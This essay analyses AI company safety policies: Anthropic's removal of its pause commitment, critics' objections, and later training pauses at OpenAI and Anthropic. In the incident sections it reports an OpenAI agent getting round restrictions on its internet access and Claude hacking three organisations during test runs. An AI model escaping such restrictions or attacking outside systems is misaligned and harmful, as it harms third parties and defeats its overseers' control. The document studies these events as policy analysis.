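Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such employees. He thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the limits on data, so under that reading the commitment was too easy to make much difference.

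### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

The next safety level, ASL-4, looked much harder to meet. Anthropic had said little about what it would require, but people generally understood that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in that time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or did something nearly as drastic.

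In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied duty to pause. The new policy keeps a demanding set of safeguards, but only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to publish reports on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety work that it considers ambitious but achievable. It doesn't promise to delay a model if it falls behind on the roadmap.

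Karnofsky argues that one company pausing alone would achieve little, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered such a period in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at the start of such a period would have no alarming evidence to show governments, and its rivals might use the pause to catch up.

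Karnofsky also thinks the old promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. The company would have had to stop if it found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but this is a damaging admission from an employee. It also suggests a problem with any policy of this kind, since we should trust a company less to run a test when it stands to lose more from the result.

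The critic of the filters objected less to this reasoning than to Anthropic encouraging people to rely on a promise it could delete. Its employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. They dismissed the critic's warning that Anthropic couldn't protect its model weights from governments. According to the critic, some people working on AI safety then planned on the assumption that China wouldn't be able to steal the most powerful models.

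Evan Hubinger, one of the employees the critic had quoted, replied that he had said only that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, not that the policy would never change. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

A promise to pause is useful only if it binds a company when pausing is unattractive, and Anthropic removed its promise once it could foresee that situation. This didn't break Anthropic's own rules, because the policy had always allowed revisions. The company had also been broadening the policy's exceptions for some time. In 2023 it said it would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Mengesha describes a later version that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

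The timing fits the interest view. Yet a company that cared only about appearances might have left the promise in place until it had to either pause or break it. Karnofsky says he considered the change urgent because a last-minute reversal would have encouraged other companies to treat all such commitments as disposable. By announcing the change early, Anthropic exposed itself to criticism it could have postponed, although publicly breaking the promise later might have embarrassed it more.

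People worried about catastrophic risk were on both sides of the revision, so it wasn't simply a case of researchers pushing for caution and a company resisting. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea, began pressing for the change in February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time. His chief critic had wanted the community to campaign for a slowdown instead of conditional promises.

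Karnofsky may have started to see things as his employer did, or he may have learned from working on the policy that the rule worked badly. He had been advising Anthropic on the policy before he took the job. His record gives the second explanation some support. METR's 2023 proposal already included an escape clause. The critic was scathing about other Anthropic employees but thought Karnofsky had been consistent over time, though another commenter disagreed.

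Whichever explanation is right, a member of the research community helped to end a commitment.

### Pausing after an incident

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, companies began to pause.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI's framework had restricted the development of "critical" models since 2023, so this written commitment may well have prompted the pause. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only seventeen days earlier, and it would probably have tightened its controls even without the commitment.

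OpenAI's later pauses look more like responses to incidents. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said the agent's behaviour prompted the September pause and that it would resume the training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

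OpenAI then halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. If that account is right, researchers inside OpenAI affected a costly decision. But any company whose earlier models had just broken into someone else's computers might hesitate to sell a new one that exceeds its instructions, even if its researchers hadn't objected. We would need to know whether managers had planned to release the model until the researchers raised their concerns.

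Anthropic's summer pause also followed an incident. On 30 July it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Anthropic had already removed the implied duty to pause from its policy, so that duty can't explain the pause.

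These pauses are weaker evidence of conviction than they might seem. A company whose models attack other businesses risks lawsuits and losing customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and find out what went wrong. Still, the pauses count against the idea that companies will never stop training unless a law or written promise obliges them to.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. This delay is harder to explain by an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps towards following the law he wants.

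Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the standards it had to meet before training could begin. It was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

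Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future ones, to make it less likely that AI systems will improve their successors without human involvement.

No published commitment seems to have required Anthropic's six-week delay in November. The White House accord contains no duty to halt, and Anthropic's February policy had dropped the idea that the company would delay development to meet its safety targets.

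This supports Karnofsky's case for flexibility, since he had said that pausing alone might still make sense in some circumstances. But Anthropic was free not to delay, and it is free to start in January. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In both cases Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met.

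Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

A few weeks earlier, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks of work would produce as much progress as twelve weeks did then. This comparison probably overstates how much progress the delay prevented, because the delay affected the first stage of one model, and Anthropic could keep improving its existing models.

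Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, eleven days after the company went public. They may have risen for another reason, because the price had been very unstable since the first day of trading. Still, the rise makes it harder to describe the delay as a pure sacrifice.

Amodei, who has never claimed that safety should always be a sacrifice, says that many people choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If so, Anthropic's restraint helps it recruit and gives its rivals a selfish reason to copy it. Google's employees used similar bargaining power in 2018, but these researchers use it before they join a company. The only evidence for how often this works is Amodei's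 own account.

METR's finding about Anthropic's speed came out only a few weeks before the delay, but it can't have given Amodei the idea of slowing down. He had already called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer. The finding may still have affected when he acted on the idea or how long he chose to wait.

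METR could study Anthropic's speed because Anthropic had invited it to review internal data and interview staff. Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', and that promise became inconvenient within weeks. thezvi thinks it is good that Anthropic and OpenAI are letting evaluators in, but that neither has given them everything it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. How much the evaluators can see will matter in January, when Anthropic has to judge whether it has met its own standard for starting to train the model.
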